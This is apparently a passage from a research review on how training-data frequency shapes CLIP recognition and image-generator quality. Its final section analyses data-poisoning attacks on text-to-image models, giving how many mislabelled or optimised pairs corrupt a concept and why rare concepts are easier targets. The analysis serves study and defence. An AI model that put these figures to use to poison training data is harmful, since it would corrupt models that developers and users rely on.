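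That is good evidence that resemblance isn't the whole explanation. However, according to the paper's appendix, pairs were ranked for removal by their similarity to ImageNet's validation images, so the control is probably weaker for the other tasks than for ImageNet.

The second control used SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts. Web datasets tend to share the same rare concepts, so if those concepts are also hard to recognise, accuracy will rise with frequency in every web dataset even if frequency has no effect. If difficulty is the cause, changing the mix should weaken the trend, but Udandarao and colleagues still found the trend in SynthCI-30M.

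SynthCI-30M doesn't fully separate frequency from difficulty either. An image generator trained on web data will probably draw concepts badly if they are rare on the web, and a matched count includes only images in which the tagging model finds the concept. Concepts that are rare on the web or hard to tell apart could therefore have low counts in SynthCI-30M too.

### Let It Wag!

Udandarao and colleagues also tested 40 CLIP models on Let It Wag!, their test of 290 rare concepts. It has 448 images per concept, which they collected from Flickr and two search engines, filtered for duplicates, and checked by hand. They kept only images from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with the training data.

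Every model did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The paper reports drops of up to 20 points, but its full results show larger drops for 26 of the 40 models, the largest being 36.8 points.

| Model and training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, CommonPool | 57.8% | 21.0% | 36.8 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI's data | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B-32, LAION-400M | 60.2% | 32.9% | 27.4 |
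| ViT-B-32, LAION-2B | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
| ViT-bigG-14, LAION-2B | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| ViT-H-14, filtered DataComp | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

Among the larger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet goes with 1.58 extra points on Let It Wag!, so the gap narrows as models improve. This is partly because models make more errors on Let It Wag! and so have more room to improve there. From the smallest to the largest LAION-2B model in the table, errors fall by similar proportions on Let It Wag! (37 percent) and ImageNet (40 percent).

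Rarity can't explain the whole drop in accuracy from ImageNet to Let It Wag!, because the LAION-400M models score 13 to 15 points lower on Let It Wag! than their average on concepts with a count of zero in the 17 classification tasks. Let It Wag! is probably harder because it contains many similar birds, dog breeds and aircraft, and the model has to choose among all 290 concepts. It is useful for comparing models on rare concepts, but the drop from ImageNet overstates the effect of frequency.

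### What the averages hide

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* shows how far individual concepts can deviate from the trend. It lists the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M for the 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten matching captions. Twelve of these classes score 50 percent or more. The three classes with exactly three captions score 88, 94 and 100 percent. Of the classes with one caption, "potter's wheel" scores 72 percent and another scores 0.

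The 29 classes average 48 percent accuracy, higher than the 32 to 38 percent that Udandarao and colleagues report on all of ImageNet for models trained on YFCC-15M. The counts may be too low, for example if people write "pottery wheel" instead of "potter's wheel", or these classes may look distinctive. In either case, a very low count is poor evidence that a model can't recognise something.

Averaging within bins hides this spread and makes the relationship look much tighter than it is. Suppose four bins contain 100 concepts each, average accuracy rises by 6 points from one bin to the next, and accuracy within each bin has a standard deviation of 30 points, about the same as among the 29 classes. The four averages would lie on a straight line, so their correlation with the logarithm of frequency would be 1. Across the 400 individual concepts, the correlation would be only 0.22, so frequency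 would account for about 5 percent of the variation. The first correlation is relevant to predicting average accuracy over many concepts, and the second to predicting accuracy on a single concept, such as accordions.

Frequency may also be a proxy for difficulty. Common names are often broad categories such as "dog", while rare ones are often breeds or species that differ in small details. Combining several tests adds to this problem, because some tests are much harder than others. In results from Parashar and colleagues, the same model trained on LAION-400M scores 79 percent on car types and 17 percent on aircraft types.

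Comparing classes within each test removes the differences between tests. Parashar and colleagues split the classes in each of nine tests into the rarest fifth and the rest. The LAION-400M model averaged 52.5 percent accuracy on the rare classes and 65.7 percent on the others. On ImageNet alone, the figures were 55.2 and 64.8 percent. Accuracy is therefore lower on rare classes even within tests, although those classes could also be harder for reasons other than rarity.

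Models may also recognize common concepts more accurately because those concepts have better pictures. A T-shirt or mobile phone appears in many shop photos, with a plain background and a caption that names the product. A wild bird may be small and half-hidden by leaves. To separate image quality from frequency, researchers would need to compare concepts that have similar counts but differ in how large and clear they are in their images.

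The trend also dips for the most frequent concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M, those with more than 10,000 pairs. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some names have several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", and some concepts are so broad that they can look very different from one image to the next. Accuracy varies more among the most frequent concepts than among moderately common ones.

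### Why CLIP depends less on frequency than a supervised classifier

A supervised classifier learns from images labeled from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* compared such classifiers with CLIP models on ImageNet and found that CLIP's accuracy depends less on class frequency. The link between frequency and accuracy also weakens as the training dataset grows. These findings are compatible with the log-linear trend, because the comparison uses individual classes rather than averages and CLIP's accuracy still depends on frequency to some extent.

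The researchers attribute much of the difference to the wrong answers that each model is trained to reject. For every training image, a supervised classifier raises the score of the correct class and lowers the scores of all the others. If there are thousands of T-shirts for every barn spider, the classifier is trained to reject "barn spider" far more often than to choose it. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the same batch, so a barn spider caption is a wrong answer for the T-shirts only when the batch also contains a barn spider, and that batch also trains the model on the right answer.

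To test this, they trained CLIP and a supervised classifier on about 450,000 ImageNet images that had text from Flickr. They first replaced CLIP's captions with a template containing the class name, so that its text held no more information than the classifier's labels. CLIP's predictions still favoured common classes much less than the classifier's did. They then made the classifier choose from a random subset of the classes at each training step. This reduced its bias to about the level of CLIP with template captions, and a subset of around 100 classes also improved accuracy. The comparison is convincing because little changed in the classifier's training except the suspected cause, the set of classes it chose from at each step.

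Other experiments identified further influences:

- Real Flickr text made CLIP both more accurate and less dependent on frequency than template captions did, and adding descriptions and tags to the titles helped further.
- Larger random samples of LAION images, up to 3.26 million, also improved both.
- CLIP benefited from YFCC-15M pairs about things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A supervised classifier can't use those pairs, because they have no label from its list.
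- More varied images within each class reduced the dependence on frequency, while a more uneven distribution of classes increased it.

CLIP's training method alone does not enable a model to recognize classes that are rare or missing in its training data. When the researchers cut some classes to one image or none, a CLIP model trained from scratch on the small dataset failed on those classes too. It did much better with a text network from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The robustness of large CLIP models therefore depends heavily on the amount and variety of their data.

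The link between frequency and accuracy also varies by subject. For models trained on at least 400 million pairs, it is weak for most of the concept lists in the study but stronger for birds, flowers and satellite images. When these large models fail on an ImageNet class, they usually confuse it with one or a few very similar classes, whereas models trained on 12 or 15 million pairs confuse it with many. More pairs may not help if the labels themselves overlap, as with ImageNet's separate classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

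### Changing the frequencies or the names

The evidence so far mostly compares different concepts, but a better test would vary how often a model trains on the same concepts. Liang and colleagues came close to this in 2026 with cluster sampling, in which a lower α gives small clusters of similar images a larger share of training. The models in the table had the same design and trained for the same length of time on samples from the same dataset.

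| α | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.4 | 38.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 36.4% | 15.6% |
| 1 (ordinary random sampling) | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 5.1% |

Accuracy on the rare concepts falls at every step as more of the training samples come from large clusters. The test images stay the same, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. This is the strongest evidence that frequency itself matters. The experiment doesn't give a slope of accuracy against frequency for individual concepts, because it samples by image cluster rather than by named concept. Changing α also affects how varied the training images are, which may be why ImageNet accuracy falls as well.

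An experiment that takes less compute uses the same trained model and test images and changes only the class name in the prompt. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym in LAION captions, such as "ATM" for "cash machine". In the table, the tail is the rarest fifth of classes in each test and the head is the rest.

| Training data and test | Head, original names | Head, frequent names | Tail, original names | Tail, frequent names |
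|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, ImageNet | 64.8% | 65.4% | 55.2% | 56.2% |
| LAION-400M, nine tests | 65.7% | 67.8% | 52.5% | 56.9% |
| LAION-2B, ImageNet | 68.0% | 68.2% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| LAION-2B, nine tests | 68.6% | 69.8% | 58.4% | 61.8% |

Across the nine tests, the gain is 4.4 points for the tail and 2.1 for the head with LAION-400M, and 3.4 and 1.2 points with LAION-2B. With LAION-400M, the gap between head and tail shrinks only from 13.2 to 10.9 points, so unfamiliar names seem to explain about a sixth of the original gap.

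The gains also vary a lot between tests. With LAION-400M, accuracy rises by 8.6 points on flowers, 6.0 on satellite images and 5.4 on textures, but by only 0.7 on ImageNet and 0.2 on birds. Many birds probably have no name more common than the one in the test. A frequent synonym may also be clearer than the original name, so frequency may not explain all of the improvement.

The method is worth trying for anyone using a CLIP model because it needs no training. However, Parashar and colleagues found it crucial to drop synonyms that could be confused with another class.

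### Common things in unusual combinations

A model may recognise a broom in a kitchen but miss it beside something that rarely appears with brooms. Counting how often two words share a caption isn't enough to study this, because a low count may only mean that one of the words is rare. Qu and Xie (2025) therefore used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

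PMI = log(p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)))

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of captions containing each word, and p(x, y) is the share containing both. The invented figures below assume a dataset of one million captions and use natural logarithms.

| Words | Captions with each | Expected together by chance | Actually together | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| broom, kitchen | 2,000 and 20,000 | 40 | 400 | 2.3 |
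| broom, airport | 2,000 and 20,000 | 40 | 4 | −2.3 |
| thimble, needle | 100 and 500 | 0.05 | 5 | 4.6 |

"Broom" and "airport" occur together about as often as "thimble" and "needle", but their PMI is far lower because they seldom occur together for how common each word is. Qu and Xie divide by slightly different totals in their formula, which shifts all the values by about the same amount and hardly affects comparisons between pairs.

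One study tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M by having it name the ImageNet object in each of 200,000 generated images, which also contained a second thing. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5 percent of images with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two concepts appear together than chance would predict, than for the 5 percent with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but this must be a correlation between averages, since the model's answer for a single image is either right or wrong. Increasing model size barely narrowed the gap, which was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest.

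An image generator may also draw unusual combinations badly, which would make the object harder to recognise. In a second test, Qu and Xie pasted a small generated picture onto a real ImageNet photo, covering at most a tenth of it. The gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75, so poor drawings of the main object can't be the whole explanation. Further training on such edited photos reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photos but made little difference on the fully generated images.

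The effect also appears in LLaVA-1.5, a chat model that uses CLIP's image network. Accuracy on two sets of open-ended questions about pictures was 15 points lower for the questions and answers with the lowest PMI. The gap was still 10 to 13 points when LLaVA used OpenAI's CLIP, even though the PMI values came from LAION-400M. Counts from open data can therefore be informative about a model whose training data is secret.

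Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found a more optimistic result. From the two retrieval tasks, they selected captions and photos whose objects all appeared in a model's training data, but never all in the same image-caption pair. The models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for photos by caption, and slightly worse when searching for captions by photo.

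Performance on the new combinations still rose with the frequencies of the separate objects. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised those frequencies with a geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their frequencies. If one object appears in 100 image-caption pairs and the other in a million, the mean is 10,000. Raising the rare object to 1,000 pairs increases the mean as much as raising the common one to 10 million, which is why they recommend balancing objects when choosing training data. This advice depends partly on their choice of mean, which they justify by assuming the model handles each object independently.

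The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In retrieval, every object in a caption helps to find the right photo, whereas in Qu and Xie's tests the second object mainly distracts from the first. Recall@10 is also easier to score well on, because the right photo only has to be among the top ten. And a combination of four objects counts as new even if three of them often appear together in the training data. CLIP can evidently handle many new combinations of familiar things, but an object is still harder to name when it appears with an unlikely one.

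## How frequency relates to the quality of generated images

Image generators draw common concepts better than rare ones on most measures. This evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence for recognition models, whose answers are either right or wrong, because researchers have to choose how to score a generated image. Some measures give high scores to attractive images even if they don't match the prompt.

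### Aesthetic and text-alignment scores

Udandarao and colleagues tested 24 text-to-image models with 0.4 to 4.3 billion parameters, most of them versions of Stable Diffusion or models built on it. The prompts came from eight sets, which include everyday scenes, bird species and relations between objects. Each model drew four pictures per prompt. The researchers then compared two automatic scores with how often the nouns in the prompts appear in LAION-Aesthetics:

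- The aesthetic score predicts how attractive people would find the picture.
- The text-alignment score, or CLIP score, is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt.

Both scores follow a log-linear trend on average. The trend is slightly weaker than the one for recognition, and Udandarao and colleagues attribute this to the high frequency of the concepts in these prompts. LAION-Aesthetics is only a stand-in for some models' training data. DALL·E Mini, for example, was trained on Conceptual Captions, CC-12M and Flickr photos.

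An aesthetic score can't show whether a model drew the right thing, because the predictor's only input is the picture. A beautiful picture of a thrush gets the same score whether the prompt was for a thrush or for a chuck-will's-widow, a North American nightjar. Scores could also rise with frequency even if a generator drew every concept equally well, provided that common concepts such as beaches make more attractive pictures than rare ones such as pay phones. A simple check would be to score real photographs of the same concepts. If those scores also rose with frequency, the subjects would explain part of the trend in generated images.

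The CLIP score takes the prompt into account, but CLIP is less accurate on rare concepts. It may give a low score to a correct picture of a rare bird, or a high score to a picture of the wrong bird. Low scores for rare concepts could therefore come from the generator, CLIP or both.

Human ratings avoid these problems. Udandarao and colleagues took ratings from HEIM, a benchmark for image generators, that covered how attractive the images were and how well they matched the prompt. The trends were inconsistent, so the researchers ran a small study of their own.

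### Whether the picture shows the right thing

In this study, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated headshots of 360 people whose names appear with different frequencies in LAION-Aesthetics captions. Six volunteers compared each image with a real photo and judged whether it accurately depicted the person, with "yes" scored as 1, "somewhat" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score rose log-linearly with frequency. These scores are better evidence than the aesthetic scores because the volunteers judged the likeness itself. But the frequency counts are rough because they come from captions alone and two people can share a name.

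Samuel and colleagues ran a similar test on objects and animals. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the prompt, and a classifier checked whether each picture showed the right class. For the rarest quarter of classes in LAION-2B, the classifier recognised only about half of the pictures. It was trained on balanced data, so its training did not favour classes that are common on the web. Its accuracy on real test photos was 88.2 percent, so even perfect pictures would not score 100 percent. An ambiguous class name such as "crane" can also make a good picture count as a failure.

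Udandarao and colleagues used three generators to make images of the 290 much rarer concepts in the Let It Wag! dataset. The images often showed the wrong aircraft model or only part of an aircraft. The generators also produced poor images of activities such as pizza tossing and cricket bowling, and of the ocarina, a small wind instrument.

The test compared the 25 rarest of these concepts with 25 frequent ones. An image-comparison model found the real photo most similar to each generated picture, and the picture counted as a success if that photo showed the right concept. The success rate was 13 points lower for the rare concepts with Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL), 11 points lower with Stable Diffusion 2 and 8 points lower with Dreamlike Photoreal. With only 25 concepts per group, the differences between the generators mean little. SD-XL's larger gap could also come from being better at frequent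 concepts rather than worse at rare ones. The real photos came from Let It Wag!, which suggests that even the "frequent" concepts were fairly rare. If so, the gap between rare and truly common concepts is probably larger.

### The imitation threshold

Verma and colleagues asked how many training images a generator needs before it can recognisably draw a particular person or copy a particular artist's style. They call this minimum the imitation threshold.

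Measuring this directly would mean training the same model many times with different numbers of images. If 100,000 images of someone exist, a search that halves the range at each step would need about 17 models. At 600,000 dollars per model, the cost would be about 10 million dollars, which is also Verma and colleagues' estimate. They instead used models that others had already trained, and compared people and artists who differ in how many images they have, with 400 in each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. The procedure had four steps:

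1. Count the images of each person or artist in the training data, using the caption search and image check described earlier.
2. Generate 200 pictures for each of five prompts, such as "Close-up headshot of X" or "A painting in the style of X", for a total of 1,000.
3. Use a model specialised in faces or artistic style to compare these pictures with the training images. The imitation score is the average cosine similarity to the ten training images that are most like the generated ones.
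4. Sort the concepts by frequency and use a change-point algorithm called PELT to find where the average score changes. The first change is the threshold.

The score uses only ten training images because a person can look very different from one photo to the next. Photos of Samuel L. Jackson vary in age, hair and beard, but the image model always showed him middle-aged and bald, with little or no beard. Comparing its images with every photo would have penalised it for leaving out his other looks. An earlier face model, Facenet, distorted the scores for some demographic groups because it was poor at telling people in those groups apart.

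| Generator | Training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

These figures, published in December 2025, replace the range of 200 to 600 images that Verma and colleagues gave in 2024, before they added the model trained on LAION-400M.

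Each threshold is an average over 1,000 repetitions on random subsets of the concepts. The standard errors are between 1 and 5 images, but they only show how precisely the repetitions determine that average. For celebrities and Stable Diffusion 1.1, the paper gives 399 ± 3 in one place and 399 ± 85 in another. Dividing 85 by the square root of 1,000 gives about 3, so 85 must be the standard deviation of the individual estimates. The standard deviation is more useful because it shows how much the threshold varies with the selection of celebrities. A different selection could easily have given 300 or 500.

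The number of images seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. For celebrities, the threshold number of images is 1.6 times as high for the model trained on LAION-400M as for Stable Diffusion 1.1, which was trained on LAION-2B. As a share of all image-caption pairs, the threshold is about nine times as high (1.5 per million versus 0.17 per million). The two models also differ in design and training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

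Stable Diffusion 2.1 has higher thresholds than 1.5 even though its training dataset is larger. Verma and colleagues think its different text encoder is the cause. As evidence, they cite the thresholds for politicians, which were 234 to 252 in the five models of the first series, which share an encoder, and 369 in version 2.1. But the first-series models also share much of their training, so the encoder may not be the cause.

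#### The assumptions and how well the checks support them

The method treats two people with the same number of images as interchangeable. To check this, Verma and colleagues compared the scores of people or artists whose counts differ by fewer than 10 images. The average difference ranged from −0.009 to 0.002 across the four groups. This is weak support for the assumption, because positive and negative differences cancel out. If half the differences were +0.2 and half were −0.2, the average would be zero even though the scores in every pair differed by 0.2. The average absolute difference would be more informative.

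A further assumption is that nothing else affects both the count and the score. For example, famous people might have better photos as well as more of them. Verma and colleagues tested this by varying the number of images directly. They chose ten politicians who became well known only after the training data was collected, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on 50 to 800 images of each. They added random LAION images to bring every training set up to 10,000 images, and showed the model each image once.

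They counted a politician as imitated when the score reached 0.26, the average for politicians above the threshold in the original model. This took 250 images, within 7 percent of the 234 they had estimated for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The agreement is encouraging but less exact than it looks, because 234 is a single estimate on all 400 politicians, and the averages in the table for versions 1.1 and 1.5 are 284 and 302. The conditions also differed greatly, since the 250 images made up 2.5 percent of the new training set, while 234 images are only about 0.00001 percent of LAION-2B.

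The method also assumes that every image of a concept contributes equally, which is doubtful for group photos.

Verma and colleagues also checked the scores against human judgement. Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities from 1 to 5 for similarity to real photos. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the imitation scores. When a rating of 3 or more counted as successful imitation, the ratings agreed with the threshold for 82.5 percent of the celebrities. For 20 art styles, the correlation with one expert's ratings was 0.91 and the agreement was 95 percent. The scores clearly measure something that people notice. The agreement is weaker evidence for the exact threshold, because many celebrities have either very few images or many thousands, so a threshold of 250 or 700 might have agreed with the ratings about as well.

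### How a steady rise and a threshold can both fit

The log-linear trend suggests that images improve gradually, while the imitation threshold suggests a jump. But a change-point algorithm can find a threshold even in scores that rise steadily, because it divides the sorted scores into groups so that the scores in each group are close to the group's average.

Suppose eight people have 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 images, and their scores rise in equal steps of 0.05 from 0 to 0.35. The best split into two groups is between 200 and 400 images, which reduces the scores' total squared distance from the average by 76 percent. The algorithm would report a threshold there, although that step is no larger than the others. Leaving out the two people with the fewest images would move the threshold to between 400 and 800 images.

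The scores of the ten politicians in the additional training look much more like a steady rise than a jump. The last column below comes from fitting a straight line to the averages against the logarithm of the number of images.

| Images | Average score | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 250 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
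| 400 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 600 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 700 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 800 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The line is:

score = −0.31 + 0.23 × log10(images)

The line is within 0.02 of every average and rises by about 0.07 each time the number of images doubles. The threshold of 250 images therefore depends on the cutoff of 0.26. It would be 200 images with a cutoff of 0.2, and 500 with a cutoff of 0.3. The line can't continue indefinitely in either direction. It reaches zero at about 22 images, and the original models score close to zero for celebrities with very few images. The full curve is probably flat at first and then rises gradually.

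Average performance across concepts can also rise steadily when a model learns each concept suddenly. Suppose a model can draw one concept only after training on 100 images of it, another after 1,000, a third after 10,000 and a fourth after 100,000. The share of these concepts it can draw rises by 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in images per concept, which is a log-linear trend. Udandarao and colleagues average over many kinds of concepts, so their trend could come from sudden jumps like these.

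A few hundred images are enough for a face, yet Samuel and colleagues found frequent failures on classes with thousands of mentions in captions. This is partly because Verma and colleagues counted images that show the person, whereas Samuel and colleagues counted words, including those used in other senses. The standards also differ. An average score of 0.26 is well below the similarity of 0.46 that Verma and colleagues required before accepting a web photo as showing a person, so many pictures just above the threshold are probably poor likenesses. A generator that has learned what faces look like in general also has to learn only how one person differs, but its training data may contain little that resembles an oxygen mask.

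Verma and colleagues hope that thresholds will help developers avoid imitation and provide evidence in copyright and privacy disputes. They stress that the method estimates a threshold for art styles as a group and can't give one for a single artist such as Van Gogh. It also can't give one for a particular person, so someone with 150 images in the dataset isn't necessarily safe from imitation, especially if captions also use another name for them.

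### Better pictures of rare concepts without more training

The easiest remedy is to use a more common name in the prompt. Parashar and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and SD-XL for a "bank swallow", and both drew the bird in the wrong colours. Both drew it correctly when asked for a "sand martin", a name for the same species that appears more often in LAION captions. When asked for the flower "thorn apple", DALL·E 3 added thorns and SD-XL drew an apple with thorns, but both drew the flower correctly when the prompt called it "datura".

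These are selected examples, and Parashar and colleagues give no success rate for generation. Frequency also isn't the only difference between the names, since "thorn apple" invites a literal reading that "datura" doesn't. Still, trying a synonym takes seconds, and if it works, the model had learned what the thing looks like under another name.

Samuel and colleagues' method, SeedSelect, changes the random noise from which the generator starts. Their idea is that a model trained on a common concept learns to turn almost any noise into a correct picture, while for a rare concept only some starting points work. SeedSelect looks for one of these with the help of a few reference images, typically three to five. It generates a picture, measures how far it is from the references, and adjusts the starting noise to reduce this loss:

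loss = λ × semantic distance + (1 − λ) × appearance distance

The semantic distance is the distance between CLIP's vector for the generated picture and the average vector for the references. The appearance distance is measured between the pictures in the compressed form the generator works with. λ sets the balance between the two. The search repeats until the loss stops falling and never changes the generator's weights. The search takes 1 to 4 minutes per picture on one A100 GPU, but a faster version takes seconds for each picture after the first search.

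In a comparison with a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on real images of each class, people chose the picture that better matched the class name and three reference images.

| Classes | Chose SeedSelect | Chose further-trained model | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, over 1 million occurrences | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| ImageNet, 10,000 to 1 million | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| ImageNet, under 10,000 | 69% | 16% | 15% |
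| CUB birds | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| iNaturalist species | 72% | 14% | 13% |

SeedSelect's advantage is largest for rare classes, as Samuel and colleagues expected. Its pictures were nearly as varied as those from ordinary Stable Diffusion. The comparison favours SeedSelect somewhat, because the method searches for pictures that resemble reference images and the raters judged partly on that resemblance. The tests also used up to 50 reference images per class, so they don't show how well the method works with three.

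Some of the improvement may come from the reference images rather than from what the model had already learned, because the search can pass on details of shape and colour through the noise. What the model learned must matter too, since SeedSelect still gives poor results for concepts with only a few examples in LAION-2B. It also has trouble copying the style of the references, and often produces realistic pictures of dogs when given sketches of them. The noise it finds works for only one prompt, so each new prompt needs a new search.

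### Newer generators and unknown training data

The newest generators in these studies, SD-XL and DALL·E 3, date from 2023, so the results don't show how well generators from 2025 and 2026 draw rare concepts or whether their imitation thresholds differ. Verma and colleagues warn that the thresholds they found may not apply to larger models or other training data.

Anyone can test a new generator for failures without its training data by repeating the experiment with ImageNet classes, generating pictures and having a classifier or human raters check them. But measuring an imitation threshold, or the gain from a tenfold rise in frequency, requires counting the image-caption pairs for each concept in the training data. Counts from LAION can still help researchers choose which concepts to test, because the same concepts tend to be rare across web datasets. Parashar and colleagues used LAION-400M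 to find concepts that DALL·E 3 draws badly, although OpenAI has not released that model's training data.

Such estimates become less reliable when developers replace alt-text with machine-written captions. If the captioning model doesn't recognise a sand martin, it may write "a small brown bird". The generator would then train on the photo without the name, so counting the name in the original captions would give too high a figure.

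## How the number of clean pairs affects the number of poisoned pairs needed

According to Shan and colleagues, earlier poisoning attacks typically needed to poison almost 20 percent of the training data. That would be 120 million pairs in a dataset of 600 million. They argue that an attack on a single concept needs far fewer, because only the clean pairs for that concept and its close relatives counteract the bad ones. Their results for models trained from scratch support this. Their results for updated models fit this argument only if the clean pairs that matter are those in the update, which are a tiny fraction of all the pairs the model has trained on.

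### The competition argument

Clean pairs about dogs, and to some extent puppies or wolves, train the network to associate the word "dog" with the right pictures. Poisoned pairs shift that association toward other pictures. Pairs about bridges or handbags hardly affect it, so adding another hundred million of them should do little to protect the word from poisoning.

On this argument, an attack's chances depend on the ratio of bad pairs to related clean pairs. If an attacker adds 1,000 bad pairs to a 600-million-pair dataset, those pairs equal 0.00017 percent of the dataset, whichever concept the attacker chooses. If semantic frequency is the right measure of related clean pairs, they equal 1.4 percent of the related clean pairs for "alien" (72,000) but only 0.005 percent of those for "portrait" (19.7 million). If the number of bad pairs needed were proportional to the number of related clean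 pairs, corrupting "portrait" would take about 270 times as many bad pairs as corrupting "alien".

*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why a model learns the false association in poisoned pairs. It treats training as matching a network of texts to a network of images, and calculates how hard the match is. Poisoning one concept can raise this difficulty by at most roughly α × ρ, where ρ is the share of poisoned pairs in the training data and α is a weight that the paper sets to 0.8. With 40 poisoned pairs in 50,000, the increase is at most about 0.0006, compared with a difficulty of 0.44 for clean data. The model should therefore learn the false association about as easily as a true one. The theory assumes that there are enough poisoned pairs and doesn't predict how many are needed.

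### Training from scratch

Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch on 1 million pairs and targeted 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles), which had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs each. The poisoned pairs were simply mislabelled. A CLIP classifier and human judges assessed the poisoned models' pictures.

| Mislabelled pairs | Share of all pairs | Relative to related clean pairs | Success (CLIP) | Success (people) |
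|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 22% | 77% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 44% | 92% | 98% |

The numbers of poisoned pairs are tiny relative to the dataset but substantial relative to the number of pairs related to the concept, as the argument implies. Poisoning can also work when most of the concept's pairs are clean. When 500 of the 2,760 pairs related to the concept (18 percent) are poisoned, most of the pictures come out wrong.

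One likely reason is that many of the 2,260 clean pairs never name the concept. For "night" and "face", semantic frequency is about seven times word frequency. If that ratio held here, only about 320 clean pairs would name the concept, fewer than the 500 poisoned pairs. Poisoned pairs may also be more consistent than clean ones. For example, every poisoned pair might match a caption about a dog with a clear picture of a cat, while some clean captions mention a dog that is barely visible or missing from the picture.

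The concepts in this experiment were fairly common. Their average share was 0.23 percent, and over 92 percent of concepts in LAION-Aesthetics have a lower semantic frequency than that. By this argument, most concepts should take fewer than 500 to 1,000 mislabelled pairs in a dataset of this size.

### Rare objects compared with common ones

Shan and colleagues separately tested whether rare concepts are easier to corrupt, which an average over 121 concepts can't show. They used 15 objects with different frequencies, and the attack worked better on the rarer ones. Its success was strongly related to semantic frequency but only weakly to word frequency.

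Word frequency and semantic frequency can lead to opposite predictions. "Neon" is an easier target than "fantasy" by word frequency, but "fantasy" is much easier by semantic frequency. The result for the 15 objects favours predictions based on semantic frequency, and it is the main reason to use that measure for poisoning despite its weaknesses as a count.

Fifteen objects are too few to measure the relationship precisely. With fifteen, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.49 to 0.93, and a correlation of 0.5 has one from about −0.02 to 0.81. Testing both measures on the same objects makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than these overlapping intervals suggest. But a different set of objects, or a different distance threshold for counting neighbours, could change the difference between the two correlations.

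### The 2 percent relation

A stronger test is to attack the same concepts while changing the number of clean pairs. Shan and colleagues did this by adding related clean pairs from LAION-Aesthetics to the from-scratch training data. They used optimised poisoned pairs, which have a stronger effect per pair than mislabelled ones, and measured how many it took to exceed 90 percent success. The number needed rose linearly with the number of related clean pairs, and was about 2 percent of that number on average.

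This is the best evidence for the competition argument, because differences between concepts can't explain it. The 2 percent figure is less reliable because it doesn't fit the paper's other results well. Across all four models, 50 optimised pairs gave 70 to 80 percent success and 200 gave more than 84 percent. For SD-XL, 100 pairs gave 85 percent and 200 gave 96 percent.

| Which clean pairs are counted | Related clean pairs | 2 percent of them | Optimised pairs in the experiments |
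|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model, whole dataset | 2,260 | 45 | 50 gave about 70–80% |
| SD-XL, pairs in a 100,000-pair update | About 164 | 3 | 100 gave 85%, 200 gave 96% |
| SD-XL, all earlier training | 986,000 | 19,720 | 100 gave 85%, 200 gave 96% |

For the from-scratch model, the prediction is of the right order but somewhat low, because 50 poisoned pairs fell short of 90 percent success. A linear relationship between clean pairs and poisoned pairs needed could explain this if the line doesn't start at zero. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 100 poisoned pairs plus 1.5 percent of the number of related clean pairs. It would then take 134 poisoned pairs for a concept with 2,260 clean pairs, or 5.9 percent, and 850 for a concept with 50,000, or 1.7 percent. Applying "2 percent" to the rarer concept would underestimate the number of poisoned pairs needed by about two-thirds.

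The 2 percent relation doesn't hold for SD-XL, whichever clean pairs are counted. Depending on the count, it gives either 3 poisoned pairs, which is far too few, or 19,720, which is far too many. That isn't surprising, because the relation comes from a model trained from scratch, while SD-XL had already learned the concepts before the attack.

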